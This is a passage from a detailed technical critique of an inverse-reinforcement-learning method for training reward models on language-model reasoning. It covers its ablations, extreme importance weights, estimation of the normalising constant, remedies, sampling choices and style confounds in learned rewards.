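Much of the benefit disappears with a smaller reward model. The 3B policy scored 31.8 in mathematics with a 1.5B reward model, and the 4B policy scored 38.7 with a 1.7B reward model. Both still beat RLOO, but only by 0.1 and 0.3 points. Replacing Claude with DeepSeek-R1, an open model, as the expert gave comparable results in mathematics, so the method doesn't seem to depend on a particular expert.

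Relabelling matters much more than its place in the paper suggests. Without it, the 3B model's mathematics average falls from 33.5 to 31.7, the same as RLOO's. Taken at face value, the reward model added nothing in mathematics until the answer checks helped to sort its training data. But AIME again accounts for 1.3 of the 1.8 points, with the same drop from three problems to one. The paper's own table contradicts its claim that relabelling helped on every mathematics test. Without relabelling, the MinervaMath score rose from 27.2 to 31.6 per cent, a gain of about 12 problems out of 272 and a larger change than on any other test except AIME.

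It is also unclear what happened to the correct rollouts in that ablation. They may have gone back into the comparison sample, where the loss would lower their scores, which is the method as derived. Or they may have dropped out of the reward training altogether, in which case the ablation would show only that extra positive examples are useful. The paper says that the correct rollouts were no longer "pseudo-expert trajectories", which fits both possibilities.

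Wu and colleagues also trained the 3B policy on the process reward alone. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 13.6 points to 59.6, not far below the 62.4 it reached with both rewards. They take this as a sign that the method recovered the reward behind the expert's behaviour. A simpler explanation is that the policy was still learning from outcomes indirectly, because the answer checks determine which rollouts the reward model learns to score highly. This explanation would not hold if the experiment also removed the answer checks from the reward model's training.

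A process reward has a clearer advantage on problems the policy can't yet solve, where the outcome reward gives no signal. When Wu and colleagues trained the 4B model on MATH problems the base model had failed, accuracy barely changed early on with the outcome reward but rose much sooner with the process reward. The process reward helps less in the main training runs because they filter out prompts on which the policy nearly always fails.

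The ablation most relevant to importance weighting compares rePIRL with a version that replaces the weighting with more policy updates. rePIRL did better in mathematics, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the weighting produced the gain.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because two things changed at once. The alternative had no weights and also trained the policy with more updates on each reward, which can do damage if the policy overfits to a poor early reward. The extra updates couldn't have made the weights unnecessary, because the policy also trains on the outcome reward and so never fully optimizes the process reward. A test of the weights alone would give every failed rollout equal weight, keep everything else the same, and repeat the run with several random seeds.

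## Extreme weights: causes, signs and remedies

Suppose the comparison sample consists of four wrong solutions to the same problem, with lengths of 500, 600, 700 and 867 tokens. If the policy's average log-probability per token is −0.3 for each solution, the log-probabilities of the full solutions are about −150, −180, −210 and −260. The log of an importance weight is r − log q, so if all four rewards are zero, the log-weights are about 150, 180, 210 and 260. The longest solution then has about e⁵⁰ times the weight of the next longest. Even if the rewards differ by as much as 2, the other three together get only about e⁻⁴⁸ of the downward push, or roughly one part in 10²¹.

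In effect, training lowers the reward of only one policy rollout, regardless of its quality. The longest solution might be sound except for an error in the last line, while the shortest might be nonsense.

### What the reward model learns from the longest rollout

The weight depends on how improbable the whole response is, and length matters only because improbability adds up over tokens. A 3,000-token response that keeps repeating one sentence is very predictable, so if its tokens average a log-probability of −0.01, its log-weight is only 30, far below any of the four. Training then lowers the scores of long, unusual failures and barely changes those of short or repetitive ones, so the reward model may learn to penalise unusual wording in general.

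These weights are correct for a reward of zero. Under the maximum-entropy model, equal rewards make every possible response equally probable, and there are vastly more 867-token responses than 500-token ones. A reward model that starts near zero therefore implies that the expert writes very long strings of random tokens. Training has to correct this by making each token reduce the reward.

The loss as derived lowers every token's score by the same amount, which reduces the reward of long responses most. It does this until the weighted average length of the comparison rollouts equals the expert's average length. If the expert's solutions average 667 tokens, the two are equal at a penalty of 0.3 per token, and all four weights are then the same.

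The loss that Wu and colleagues give for rePIRL averages token scores, so it lacks this correction. The weights appear to use sums, and without the correction they could stay extreme for the whole run. The paper's hyperparameter table lists a limit of 10 on the reward model's gradient but no limit on the weights. Clipping a gradient shrinks the whole update without changing its direction, so the part that lowers scores would still come entirely from the longest failed rollout.

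### How fast the problem grows with length

Even after the reward model has learned the average log-probability of a token, smaller differences in the log-weights remain. Each token contributes its score minus its log-probability to the log-weight. If these contributions vary independently with standard deviation s, the log-weight of a response of T tokens has variance σ² = Ts². As a sum of many small independent terms, the log-weight is roughly normal, so the weights are roughly *log-normal*.

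The effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², which equals the number of rollouts times the square of the average weight, divided by the average squared weight. Suppose the weights are log-normal and their logarithms have mean μ and variance σ². In a large sample, the average weight is then close to exp(μ + σ²/2) and the average squared weight is close to exp(2μ + 2σ²), so the effective fraction of the sample is close to exp(−σ²).

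A standard deviation of 0.1 per token means that the probabilities the reward model and the policy assign to a token typically differ by about 10 per cent. Over 1,000 independent tokens, σ² is 10, and the effective sample size is about one for every 22,000 rollouts. Real tokens are not independent, which can make σ² much larger. If the difference is the same throughout each ten-token phrase, σ² is 100.

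The effective sample size overstates how many rollouts are needed to estimate Z. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the number is roughly exp(KL), where KL is the divergence of the target distribution (here exp(r)/Z) from the sampling distribution (here the policy). For log-normal weights, KL is σ²/2, half the exponent in the effective sample size.

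| Tokens in the response | σ² | Rollouts per effective rollout | exp(KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 5 | 148 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 22,000 | 148 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 485 million | 22,000 |

The last column is only a guide to the order of magnitude. The theorem allows a margin of about one standard deviation of the log-weight in the exponent, which at 1,000 tokens is a factor of 24 in either direction. It also gives little information when the log-weights are widely scattered around their mean. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) gives a single necessary and sufficient condition in place of the original theorem's separate upper and lower bounds.

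The two columns differ because a few enormous weights can dominate the variance while adding little to Z. Chatterjee and Diaconis give the example of using tosses of a fair coin to learn about 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. Their rule gives a sample size of about 3,700, while the variance gives about 2.8 million. The larger number is still useful as a guarantee, because *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that a sample much larger than the average squared weight (with weights scaled to average 1) is enough to estimate any bounded quantity accurately.

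Under either rule, the number of rollouts needed grows exponentially with their length. At 1,000 tokens, half of Z comes from rollouts whose log-weights are more than 3.2 standard deviations above the policy's mean. The policy generates about one such rollout in 1,300, so a batch of eight has a 0.6 per cent chance of containing one. The weight on a pair of responses is the product of two importance ratios, which doubles σ².

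### Why the estimate of log Z is too low

With fewer than exp(KL) rollouts, the estimate of Z will probably be too low, as Chatterjee and Diaconis also proved. The estimate is right on average, so it must be far too high in the few batches where a rare rollout appears.

The loss contains log Z, and taking the logarithm shrinks those few large overestimates. The average of the logarithm is therefore below the logarithm of the average. For 1,000-token responses with σ² = 10, a single rollout gives an estimate of log Z that is 5 too low on average. With eight rollouts, it is between 0.5 and 2.6 too low. (The average of eight weights lies between an eighth of the largest weight and the largest weight itself, and the largest of eight normal draws is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean.)

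The error in the estimate of log Z grows as the importance weights spread out. Because the reward model controls that spread, the error affects the gradient, whereas a constant error would not. Training can therefore lower the estimated loss by assigning high reward where samples rarely fall, without fitting the expert any better.

In the four-response example, the lagging policy writes A 1 per cent of the time, while the expert writes it half the time. Only 7.7 per cent of batches of eight policy rollouts contain an A. The downward push on A's reward is at most 1 in those batches and zero in the rest, so it averages at most 0.077. The upward push is always 0.5, so A's reward rises without limit, even if every batch is fresh. In general, a response's reward can settle only if its chance of appearing in the comparison sample is greater than the expert's probability of writing it, which for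 A requires at least 69 policy rollouts.

Adding the expert rollouts to the comparison sample solves this for the responses that the expert wrote. It doesn't help with responses that are absent from both sources but superficially resemble the expert's. Suppose the expert's proofs use a lot of formal notation, and the reward model learns to score formal notation highly wherever it occurs. A page of symbols with no argument will then get a high score. If the policy produces such a page once in 10,000 attempts, it will almost never be in the comparison sample, so the estimate of Z will leave it out.

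The policy trains on this reward, so it may learn to write pages of symbols. Those pages then appear in the next comparison sample, and their reward falls. This correction works only while the reward model is still training. If a team freezes the reward model before the policy starts producing such pages, the error remains for anyone who uses the model later.

### What to log during training

Each prompt has its own Z, so an engineer should compute these quantities for each prompt separately.

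The **effective sample size** is one over the sum of the squared normalised weights. It is 1.0 for the four failed solutions. A low value reliably indicates a problem, but a high value is only weak evidence that the estimate is sound. In the earlier example of 16 rollouts from the lagging policy, most batches contain no A, and the estimate of Z is then half what it should be. The effective sample size of such a batch is still about 14 out of 16. If one A does appear, it drops to 1.3.

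Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that the estimated variance fails in a similar way, because it can be small even when the sample is far too small for an accurate answer. They suspect that versions based on normalised weights have the same flaw but say they have no proof. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes an effective sample size based on KL, the exponential of the entropy of the normalised weights. For weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it gives 2.6, while the usual formula gives 1.9. It also does not account for rollouts that are missing from the batch.

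**Largest normalised weight.** Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest averaging the largest normalised weight over repeated samples and accepting the sample size if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. With n rollouts the largest weight is at least 1/n, so that threshold needs more than 100 rollouts per prompt. With four or eight rollouts, the engineer can only track how far the largest weight is above 1/4 or 1/8. Chatterjee and Diaconis also show that the test can fail. If the sampler chooses evenly among a huge number of items and the target distribution puts half its probability on one of them, the largest weight is small until that item is drawn.

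**Correlation with length.** Across the four failures, the correlation between log-weight and number of tokens is 1. If it stays high after the early updates, the reward model hasn't learned how much to penalize each token. This check is probably the most useful one for text because it needs no extra computation and points to a specific fault.

**Pareto k.** This diagnostic fits the generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest weights in a sample. The distribution's shape parameter, k, measures how heavy the tail is. When k is above zero, only moments up to about order 1/k are finite, so the variance is infinite when k is above 0.5. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) recommends a warning when the estimate of k exceeds the smaller of 1 − 1/log₁₀(S) and 0.7, where S is the number of samples. The limit is 0.5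 for 100 samples and 0.67 for 1,000.

Weights for text of limited length always have finite variance, because there are only finitely many responses. Vehtari and colleagues argue that the diagnostic is still useful in such cases, because the upper bound on the weights can be so high that the estimate behaves, at any practical sample size, as if the variance were infinite.

The fit uses the largest 20 per cent of the S weights, or the largest 3√S if that is fewer. Rounded down, this gives no weights from four rollouts and one from eight, so a training batch has too few to fit. An engineer could instead occasionally draw 1,000 rollouts for each of a few prompts and fit the 94 largest weights for each prompt. This takes some generation time but no training.

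**Weights of the expert rollouts.** One pass of the policy over the expert's text gives log q for each expert rollout, which is enough to compute its weight, exp(r)/q. If these weights are far above any in the policy's batch, the estimate of Z is missing high-weight rollouts. In the 16-rollout example, the largest weight in a batch without A is 0.68, while A's weight is 50. Once the reward fits the expert, the average log-weight of the expert rollouts minus log Z is the KL in Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule. If the estimate of log Z is too low, this KL comes out too high, and the rule overestimates the number of rollouts needed.

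### Limiting the weights

The table compares the remedies when the 500-token failure has a reward of 2 and the other three have a reward of 0. It shows each rollout's share of the downward push.

| Treatment | 500 tokens | 600 | 700 | 867 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Truncate at √S times the average weight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Cap each share at 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.8 |
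| Raise to the power 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Raise to the power 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 3.4 |
| Divide log-weights by length | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| Score relative to a reference model | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.9 |

**Clipping**, or truncation, replaces any weight above a limit with the limit. Vehtari and colleagues discuss a rule by Ionides that sets the limit at √S times the average weight, where S is the number of rollouts. The rule guarantees finite variance as long as the average weight is finite. With four rollouts the limit is twice the average, so a weight that makes up nearly the whole sum is only halved, and a weight of e²⁶⁰ would still be far larger than one of e²¹⁰.

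Vehtari and colleagues found that truncation often cuts the largest weights too severely. Their method, Pareto smoothing, fits a Pareto curve to the largest weights and replaces them with evenly spaced quantiles of that curve. In a test with exponential distributions, it always had lower error than untreated weights and nearly always lower error than truncation. But four rollouts are too few to provide the large weights needed to fit the curve.

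Capping each rollout's share spreads the push over more rollouts. With a cap of 0.4, the two rollouts with the largest weights each get 0.4 and the third gets the remaining 0.2, so the shares depend only on the order of the weights. Here the weights rank the rollouts by length, so the rollout with the highest reward still gets nothing.

Clipping also changes the reward that the reward model learns. In the lagging-policy example, with all rewards at zero, A's weight is 100, and a fixed limit of 10 cuts it to a tenth. If the code treats the clipped weights as constants in the gradient and the sample is large, training raises A's reward and lowers the others until A gets half the downward push. The rewards then settle with A's 13.7 above B's, instead of the correct 0.51.

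If the code instead clips inside the loss and differentiates the result, the gradient has no term that lowers A's reward, because a weight fixed at the limit no longer changes with the reward. A's reward then rises for as long as training continues. The same term disappears for any response once its reward becomes high relative to its probability.

**Raising weights to a power α below 1** multiplies every log-weight by α, which shrinks the gaps due to length and reward by the same factor. A power of 0.1 leaves the weights of the four failures almost as uneven as before. A power of 0.01 gives an acceptable effective sample size, but then a 2-point difference in reward changes a weight by only 2 per cent.

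The bias has a simple formula. In a large sample, the push on a response is proportional to q × (exp(r)/q)^α, and setting this equal to the expert's probability gives

r = log q + (1/α) log(p/q) + a constant

With α = 1, this equals log p, which is correct. A smaller power exaggerates every difference between the expert and the policy. For the lagging policy, the gap between A and B is 0.51 with a power of 1 (no flattening), 0.99 with 0.9, 4.8 with 0.5 and 426 with 0.01. The bias disappears when the policy matches the expert, so mild flattening late in training does little harm.

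**Dividing log-weights by length.** Dividing each log-weight by the response's length gives all four failures a log-weight of about 0.3, so they share the push equally. The effective sample size is at its maximum, but the weights no longer distinguish one failure from another. Dividing the log-weight of a 500-token response by 500 is the same as raising the weight to the power 1/500, so the bias formula applies with a tiny α. For responses of this length, the loss is practically unweighted, and rewards keep growing until something else stops them.

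**Ratios to a mixture.** Using the mixture density in the denominator limits the weights of responses that the policy has yet to learn, but the policy generated the four failures itself. If a fine-tuned model of the expert gives these failures no more probability than the policy does, the mixture density is between half of q and q. Each log-weight then rises by at most 0.7, and the longest failure still dominates the other three.

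Using the reward model's own density keeps every weight below twice Z, but early in training it moves the problem to the expert solutions. Suppose the comparison sample also contains four expert solutions, each with a log-probability of −300 under the policy. While the rewards are near zero, these four have the largest ratios, so they receive almost all of the downward push, which cancels their upward push. The longest failure receives about a billionth of the downward push, and all eight rewards hardly change.

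**Scoring relative to a reference model.** The starting reward causes most of the unevenness in the four-rollout example, so the most direct remedy is to start from a better one. The reward becomes log π_ref(τ) + s(τ), where π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting policy and s is the network's output. The weight is then π_ref exp(s)/q, which equals exp(s) at the start of training, when q = π_ref. In the table, the first failure gets 71 per cent of the push because its score is 2 points higher, and length has no effect. The effective sample size is only 1.9, but the unevenness now comes from the scores.

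This doesn't bias the reward. The full reward still settles at log p, and the network only has to learn how the expert differs from the reference model. The policy then trains on s with the usual KL penalty against the reference model. As the policy moves away from that model, the weights become more uneven again, at the rate in the earlier table. If they become too uneven, the engineer can make the current policy the new reference model and subtract the change in log π_ref from the score so that the full reward stays the same. Computing the new score then requires a frozen copy of each reference model.

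**Smaller policy steps** help when the comparison sample includes rollouts from earlier policies, but they slow training. The variance σ² grows with the square of the change per token. If one update shifts token log-probabilities by a standard deviation of 0.1, a 1,000-token rollout from the old policy has σ² = 10. With a shift of 0.03, σ² is 0.9, and the effective size of the old sample is 41 per cent of its actual size.

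For fresh rollouts, how extreme the weights get depends on the distance between the policy and exp(r)/Z. Smaller policy steps alone would increase this distance, because the policy would fall further behind the reward. Updating the reward model more slowly or training the policy longer on each reward would reduce it. Neither remedy helps much with the four failures at the start of training, where the reward is on the wrong scale.

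**More samples.** Extra rollouts reduce both the noise and the shortfall in log Z without biasing the reward. They help when the log-weights are already moderate. With σ² = 4, exp(KL) is about 7, and 64 rollouts per prompt would probably give a usable estimate. With σ² = 20, the exp(KL) rule gives 22,000 rollouts per prompt. In the four-failure example, sampling 40 failures instead of four would probably just produce a longer failure that takes all the weight.

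For language models, it makes sense to start with a reference model, keep σ² small enough for the number of rollouts per prompt, and add expert rollouts to cover what the policy misses. A loose cap can then limit the occasional extreme weight, but a cap that applies more often than that changes the learned reward.

Policy training also uses importance ratios, but they correct the policy's loss rather than the reward model's. Wu and colleagues generate a batch of rollouts and update the policy several times on parts of it, so by the later updates the policy differs slightly from the one that generated the batch. The ratio is the new policy's probability divided by the old policy's, and it corrects the estimated policy update for this difference. Their clip ratio of 0.2 limits the effect of ratios outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2.

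That range is reasonable because the two policies are a few small updates apart, but it isn't a guide to a sensible limit for exp(r)/q, which compares the policy with an unnormalised reward. If the clip works token by token, as is usual, it only loosely restricts the ratio for a full response, because 1,000 tokens with a ratio of 1.2 each multiply to about e¹⁸². Evidence that clipping or length normalisation stabilises policy training therefore doesn't show that either gives a correct reward model.

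### Do weights matter in networks that fit all their data?

Importance weights may have little lasting effect on a large network. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights clearly changed how many images the network classified as dogs early in training, but the effect had mostly gone after 1,000 passes through the data. On average, 82 per cent of 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, while models that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78 per cent of the time. The effect also faded in a language model trained to detect paraphrases.

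A large network can classify every training example correctly, which helps explain why the effect of importance weights fades during training. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including three copies of it. If the classes are separable, long training with the usual loss moves a linear classifier towards the boundary with the widest margin on both sides, and copying a point doesn't move that boundary. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of the fading.

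Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large network parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, each restored some of the effect of the importance weights. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. They were uneasy about using regularisation this way, because the strength of the correction then depends on the regularisation setting, which has no obvious connection with the weights.

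Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the fading effect of importance weights to the loss rather than the size of the network. Under cross-entropy, the loss on an example shrinks exponentially as its score improves, so the effect of any fixed weight soon becomes negligible. They used a loss that shrinks as a power of the score instead, and proved that the weights then affect the final boundary of a linear classifier. In image experiments, classifiers trained with their weighted loss were up to 9 per cent more accurate than those trained with weighted cross-entropy.

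In their theory, the best weights were roughly the cube of the standard ones, which increases the differences between weights instead of flattening them. This is compatible with the case for reducing extreme weights, because their problem was a known imbalance between two classes, and none of the weights depended on estimating a sum like Z from a few samples.

The reward model's loss also depends exponentially on its scores. Wang and colleagues note that the effect of additive corrections to a score, such as subtracting log q, fades in the same way unless training stops early or includes regularisation. A large reward model trained for many passes over the same stored rollouts can keep widening the gap between expert and policy scores, so the correction for q matters less and less.

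For text, the effect of the weights would take a long time to fade, because log q is in the hundreds and the scores would have to grow to that size first. Wu and colleagues make only two passes over their problems and generate new rollouts each time, which is far from 1,000 passes over fixed data. In a run like theirs, the weights probably affect nearly everything the reward model learns, including any errors caused by extreme weights. This is an inference from classifiers with weights of at most 256. A direct test would train two reward models on the same stored rollouts, one with weights and one without, and check after each pass whether they still rank new responses differently.

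## How the sampling distribution shapes the learned reward

With unlimited rollouts and a flexible enough reward model, correct importance weights lead to the same learned reward whichever policy generated the comparison sample. In practice, there are only a few rollouts per prompt, and the reward model has to generalise from them. The sampling distribution then determines which of its mistaken generalisations training can correct.

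### What training leaves undetermined

If no expert or policy rollout contains a proof by exhaustive search, the reward model could score such a proof 10 or −10 with the same training loss. The score then depends only on how the network generalises from the sampled rollouts.

More rollouts from the same distribution may not help. Finn and colleagues gave two older methods larger fixed samples on three simulated robot tasks, and performance generally didn't improve. They attribute this to drawing all the samples from one distribution.

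A reward model that is too simple to represent log p can also make the learned reward depend on the policy. In the four-response example, suppose the network can't distinguish A from B or C from D, so it learns only the gap between the two pairs. With an exact Z, the weighted loss gives a gap of 1.39 for any policy. The classifier with log q in its logit gives 1.25 when the policy produces A 10 per cent of the time, and 1.10 when the lagging policy produces it 1 per cent of the time. These figures assume unlimited samples. The classifier's loss measures errors on responses from the expert and the policy, so changing the policy changes the gap that minimizes the loss.

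Even perfect coverage doesn't determine the scores of individual steps. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that full knowledge of the expert's policy leaves one free number for every state. For text without discounting, the score of a token can be

log p(token | text so far) + v(text before the token) − v(text after it)

for any function v. If v is zero at the end of a response, the extra terms cancel along the way, and only a constant for the prompt remains. A three-step solution with log-probabilities of −1, −2 and −1 could therefore have step scores of +5, −2 and −7, because both sets add up to −4. Cao and colleagues show that expert behaviour under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can remove the ambiguity. Neither is easy to arrange for text, where every action just appends a token.

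The ambiguity is harmless when the policy trains on the total for a finished response. It matters if someone uses the step scores to locate the first mistake in a proof, or if a response reaches the length limit before finishing. The total for an unfinished response includes the value of v where the response stopped, so a policy might gain reward by never finishing. Including unfinished rollouts in the comparison sample would help prevent this.

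### Random, near-expert, current and pooled rollouts

| Source of comparison rollouts | What they constrain | What they leave unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The difference between expert work and gibberish | Plausible but wrong responses |
| Near the expert | The effect of small changes to expert work | The policy's own kinds of mistake |
| Current policy | What the policy writes now | Mistakes it has stopped making |
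| All policies so far, plus the expert | Everything that training has visited | Responses that none of them wrote |

Random sampling was reasonable for Boularias and colleagues, whose racetrack reward had only three features, but it is infeasible for text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a uniform sampler gives each token a log-probability of −11.5. If the expert's tokens have an average log-probability of −0.3 under the expert, the KL divergence is about 11.2 per token. For 1,000-token rollouts, the exp(KL) rule then gives a required sample size of about e¹¹²⁰⁰.

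The reward model learns much more about details from rollouts that differ only slightly from expert rollouts. For example, it learns that a sign matters from an expert proof with that sign changed. Fanconi and colleagues included such corrupted copies among their negative examples. But a policy in training makes mistakes that no one would produce by editing a good proof, such as repeating a paragraph or answering a different question.

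The current policy's rollouts do include those mistakes, so they are the natural choice if only the policy will be used. They are less suitable if the reward model will be reused. Once the policy stops repeating paragraphs, the reward model can stop penalising repetition, just as Cai and colleagues' judge stopped detecting old tricks. A new policy trained from scratch may then get a high reward for repeating paragraphs.

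Pooling old rollouts with current ones helps prevent the reward from rising on old failures. An old failure with a low reward has a tiny importance weight, so it barely affects training. If an update raises its reward by mistake, its weight grows exponentially with the reward, and the loss lowers the reward again. Pooled rollouts seem clearly better for a reward that will be used after its policy is replaced, even if each batch includes only a few old ones.

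### Guided cost learning on a real robot

In 2016, Finn and colleagues compared a fixed sample with an adaptive one on a PR2 robot. A person recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations per task by moving the robot's arm by hand. In one task, the robot had to place a plate, without breaking it, in a particular slot of a dish rack. In the other, it had to pour 15 almonds into a cup, and the score was the percentage that landed in the cup, averaged over two cup positions.

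The baseline, the relative entropy method of Boularias and colleagues, drew its comparison samples from a controller fitted to the demonstrations, so the samples stayed near the expert's behavior. Guided cost learning started from the same kind of controller but updated it as the reward changed.

| | Fixed sampling | Guided cost learning, policy trained with the reward | Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the finished reward |
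|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a dish | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

The baseline's fixed sample was larger than the sample guided cost learning used. For the dish task, the baseline learned its reward from 100 rollouts and guided cost learning from 90. For pouring, the baseline used 150 rollouts at each cup position, while guided cost learning used 75 at one and 130 at the other.

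The difference between 84.7 and 10 per cent overstates how much adaptive sampling improved the learned reward. The baseline finishes learning its reward before it trains a policy, so its 10 per cent is more comparable with the 34 per cent in the last column. Adaptive sampling still produced a better reward by that measure, but most of its advantage came from training the policy and the reward together. A reward that keeps changing only needs to be accurate near the current policy's rollouts, and each round corrects it for the next set. The finished pouring reward had to guide a new policy from its first attempts onward, and it often failed.

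The inputs to the reward may explain why the dish reward transferred and the pouring reward didn't. For the dish, the network received the gripper's position relative to the target slot, so a new slot produced inputs similar to the old ones. For pouring, it had to infer the cup's position from camera features. Finn and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations covered only a small part of the possible variation, and that rollouts on a new cup position supplied some of the rest. They describe the learned rewards as local, and recommend keeping the policy and discarding the reward in such cases. This is sensible for a robot that needs one skill, but it doesn't help a team that wants the reward model itself.

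These results are old and come from networks with one hidden layer and a test with two cup positions. The gap between a co-trained policy and a retrained one has since appeared in other settings, and it is still the best reason not to judge a reward by the policy trained alongside it.

### When the reward model learns the expert's style

Mixing expert and policy rollouts creates a *distribution mismatch* if the two sources differ in ways unrelated to quality. Finn and colleagues note this problem in the robot experiments, where camera images from demonstrations can look very different from images of the robot acting alone, particularly when a person guides the arm. A reward model that takes raw images as input could learn to reward the person's presence.

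In text, expert and policy rollouts differ in length, layout and phrasing. Suppose a problem has four possible solutions, one for each combination of right or wrong and formal or plain style. The expert is right 90 per cent of the time and formal 90 per cent of the time. The policy is right half the time and formal 10 per cent of the time.

| | Right, formal | Right, plain | Wrong, formal | Wrong, plain |
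|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert probability | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Policy probability | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Weighted reward, log p | −0.21 | −2.41 | −2.41 | −4.61 |
| Classifier score without log q | 2.79 | −1.61 | 0.59 | −3.81 |
| The same score once the policy is right 90 per cent of the time | 2.20 | −2.20 | 2.20 | −2.20 |

The classifier without log q scores an incorrect solution in a formal style higher than a correct one in a plain style. Style changes its score by 4.4 points and correctness by 2.2, because the policy differs more from the expert in style. Once the policy is correct as often as the expert, correctness no longer affects the score.

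Correct importance weights prevent this exaggeration, and the weighted reward doesn't change as the policy improves. But the weights don't remove style from the reward. The expert is formal as reliably as it is right, so log p rewards formality and correctness equally, and a right solution in plain style gets the same reward as a wrong one in formal style. The maximum-entropy model treats everything the expert does consistently as something the expert values. Only other information can distinguish the expert's habits from what makes a solution good, such as answer checks or experts with different styles.

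Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, tested how the choice of examples affects this problem. They had GPT-4 write 25,600 harmless and 42,700 helpful responses to prompts from an Anthropic dialogue dataset, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on the first set and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the second. They then trained classifiers as reward models on three pairs of sources:

- the initial model's responses as negatives and GPT-4's as positives
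- the fine-tuned model's responses as negatives and GPT-4's as positives
- the initial model's responses as negatives and the fine-tuned model's as positives

Sun and van der Schaar expected a reward model trained on the first pair, the obvious choice, to detect GPT-4's verbs and formatting. They expected the second pair to be even worse because the fine-tuned model is closer to GPT-4 in quality, which leaves fewer other differences to detect. In the third pair, both sets come from versions of the same model.

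They used each reward model to choose the best of several responses from the fine-tuned model, and scored the choices with public reward models. The reward model trained on the third pair did best on both tasks. It matched or beat a reward model trained on human preferences, without using any preference data itself. GPT-4 judged its choices better than the fine-tuned model's ordinary responses 68 per cent of the time on harmlessness and 93 per cent on helpfulness. Compared with the preference-trained model's choices, its choices won 42 per cent of the time and lost 23 per cent on harmlessness, but won 32 per cent and lost 38 per cent on helpfulness. GPT-4 had also written the demonstrations, so it isn't an independent judge.

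The result supports avoiding two unrelated sources, but the third pair may have succeeded partly because of how it was tested. Fine-tuning copies style as well as substance. In the four-solution example, if the fine-tuned model were formal 90 per cent of the time but correct only 70 per cent of the time, the classifier would weight style about five times as heavily as correctness. This does little harm when all the candidates come from the fine-tuned model, since most are formal. It could do much more harm when a policy trains on the reward, or when the candidates come from elsewhere.

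The third reward model also learns nothing about the expert beyond what fine-tuning captured. With unlimited data, its score would be the log of the ratio of the fine-tuned model's probability to the initial model's, which an engineer can compute without training a reward model. That log ratio would be a useful baseline.

Later work, including the R-AIRL paper that van der Schaar co-wrote, has instead mostly relied on programs that check answers. No program can check an essay or a grant proposal that way.

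### When good policy rollouts count as failures

A policy in training sometimes succeeds at the task, but a classifier that labels rollouts by their source still counts those successes as negative examples. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes how this gets worse with training. At first, only the expert succeeds, so success reliably identifies an expert rollout. Later, the policy succeeds too, and the classifier can reduce its loss only by finding quirks in the expert's rollouts. In the extreme case, a successful policy rollout can score as low as a failure, as in the last row of the table above, where right and wrong plain solutions both score −2.20.

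Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, propose treating policy rollouts as unlabelled instead of negative. Suppose a share η of them are successes. The average loss on the failures is unknown, but it can be estimated by taking the loss on all policy rollouts and subtracting the part due to successes. Expert rollouts stand in for those successes. With D as the estimated probability of success, the loss is

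η × expert average of −log D + max(−β, policy average of −log(1 − D) − η × expert average of −log(1 − D))

The expression after −β estimates a loss on failures, which can't be negative. A large network can make the estimate negative by overfitting, so the max stops it from falling below −β, a small allowance for noise. (The paper's expanded formula for imitation swaps the expert and policy averages in this expression, but its general formula has them in the right place.)

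If the expert always succeeds, and successful rollouts look the same from either source, an ordinary classifier gives a successful rollout a score of 1/(1 + η), where η is the policy's success rate. The score falls from 0.91 when the policy succeeds a tenth of the time to 0.5 when it always succeeds. With the positive-unlabelled loss, the score stays at 1 regardless of the policy's success rate. Xu and Denil report that this loss outperformed a strengthened version of generative adversarial imitation learning by a large margin, in tests that included two robot manipulation tasks with camera images.

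The correction depends on the expert's successes resembling the policy's. If a stylistic feature separates the two sources perfectly and β is zero, a classifier that detects this feature and one that detects real success both reach a loss of almost zero, so the loss does not favor the one that detects success. The engineer also has to supply η, which rises as the policy improves. A program that can check answers can measure η, but it can also label each rollout directly, which makes the correction unnecessary. The method is therefore most useful for tasks without a checker, where η is hardest to know.

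### Responses that neither source writes

Expert and policy rollouts still cover only a tiny part of all possible text. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) shows how a learned reward can fail outside its training data even with perfect supervision. The experiment trained reward models on steps from an expert's rollouts to predict the true reward in simple grid worlds. In one world, the learned reward closely matched the true reward on those steps but had picked up a spurious feature, and its values changed when the experimenters altered the world. One alteration distorted the reward but still led to a good policy. In another, an agent following the learned reward would have gone to an object that destroyed the goal and received a true return of zero.

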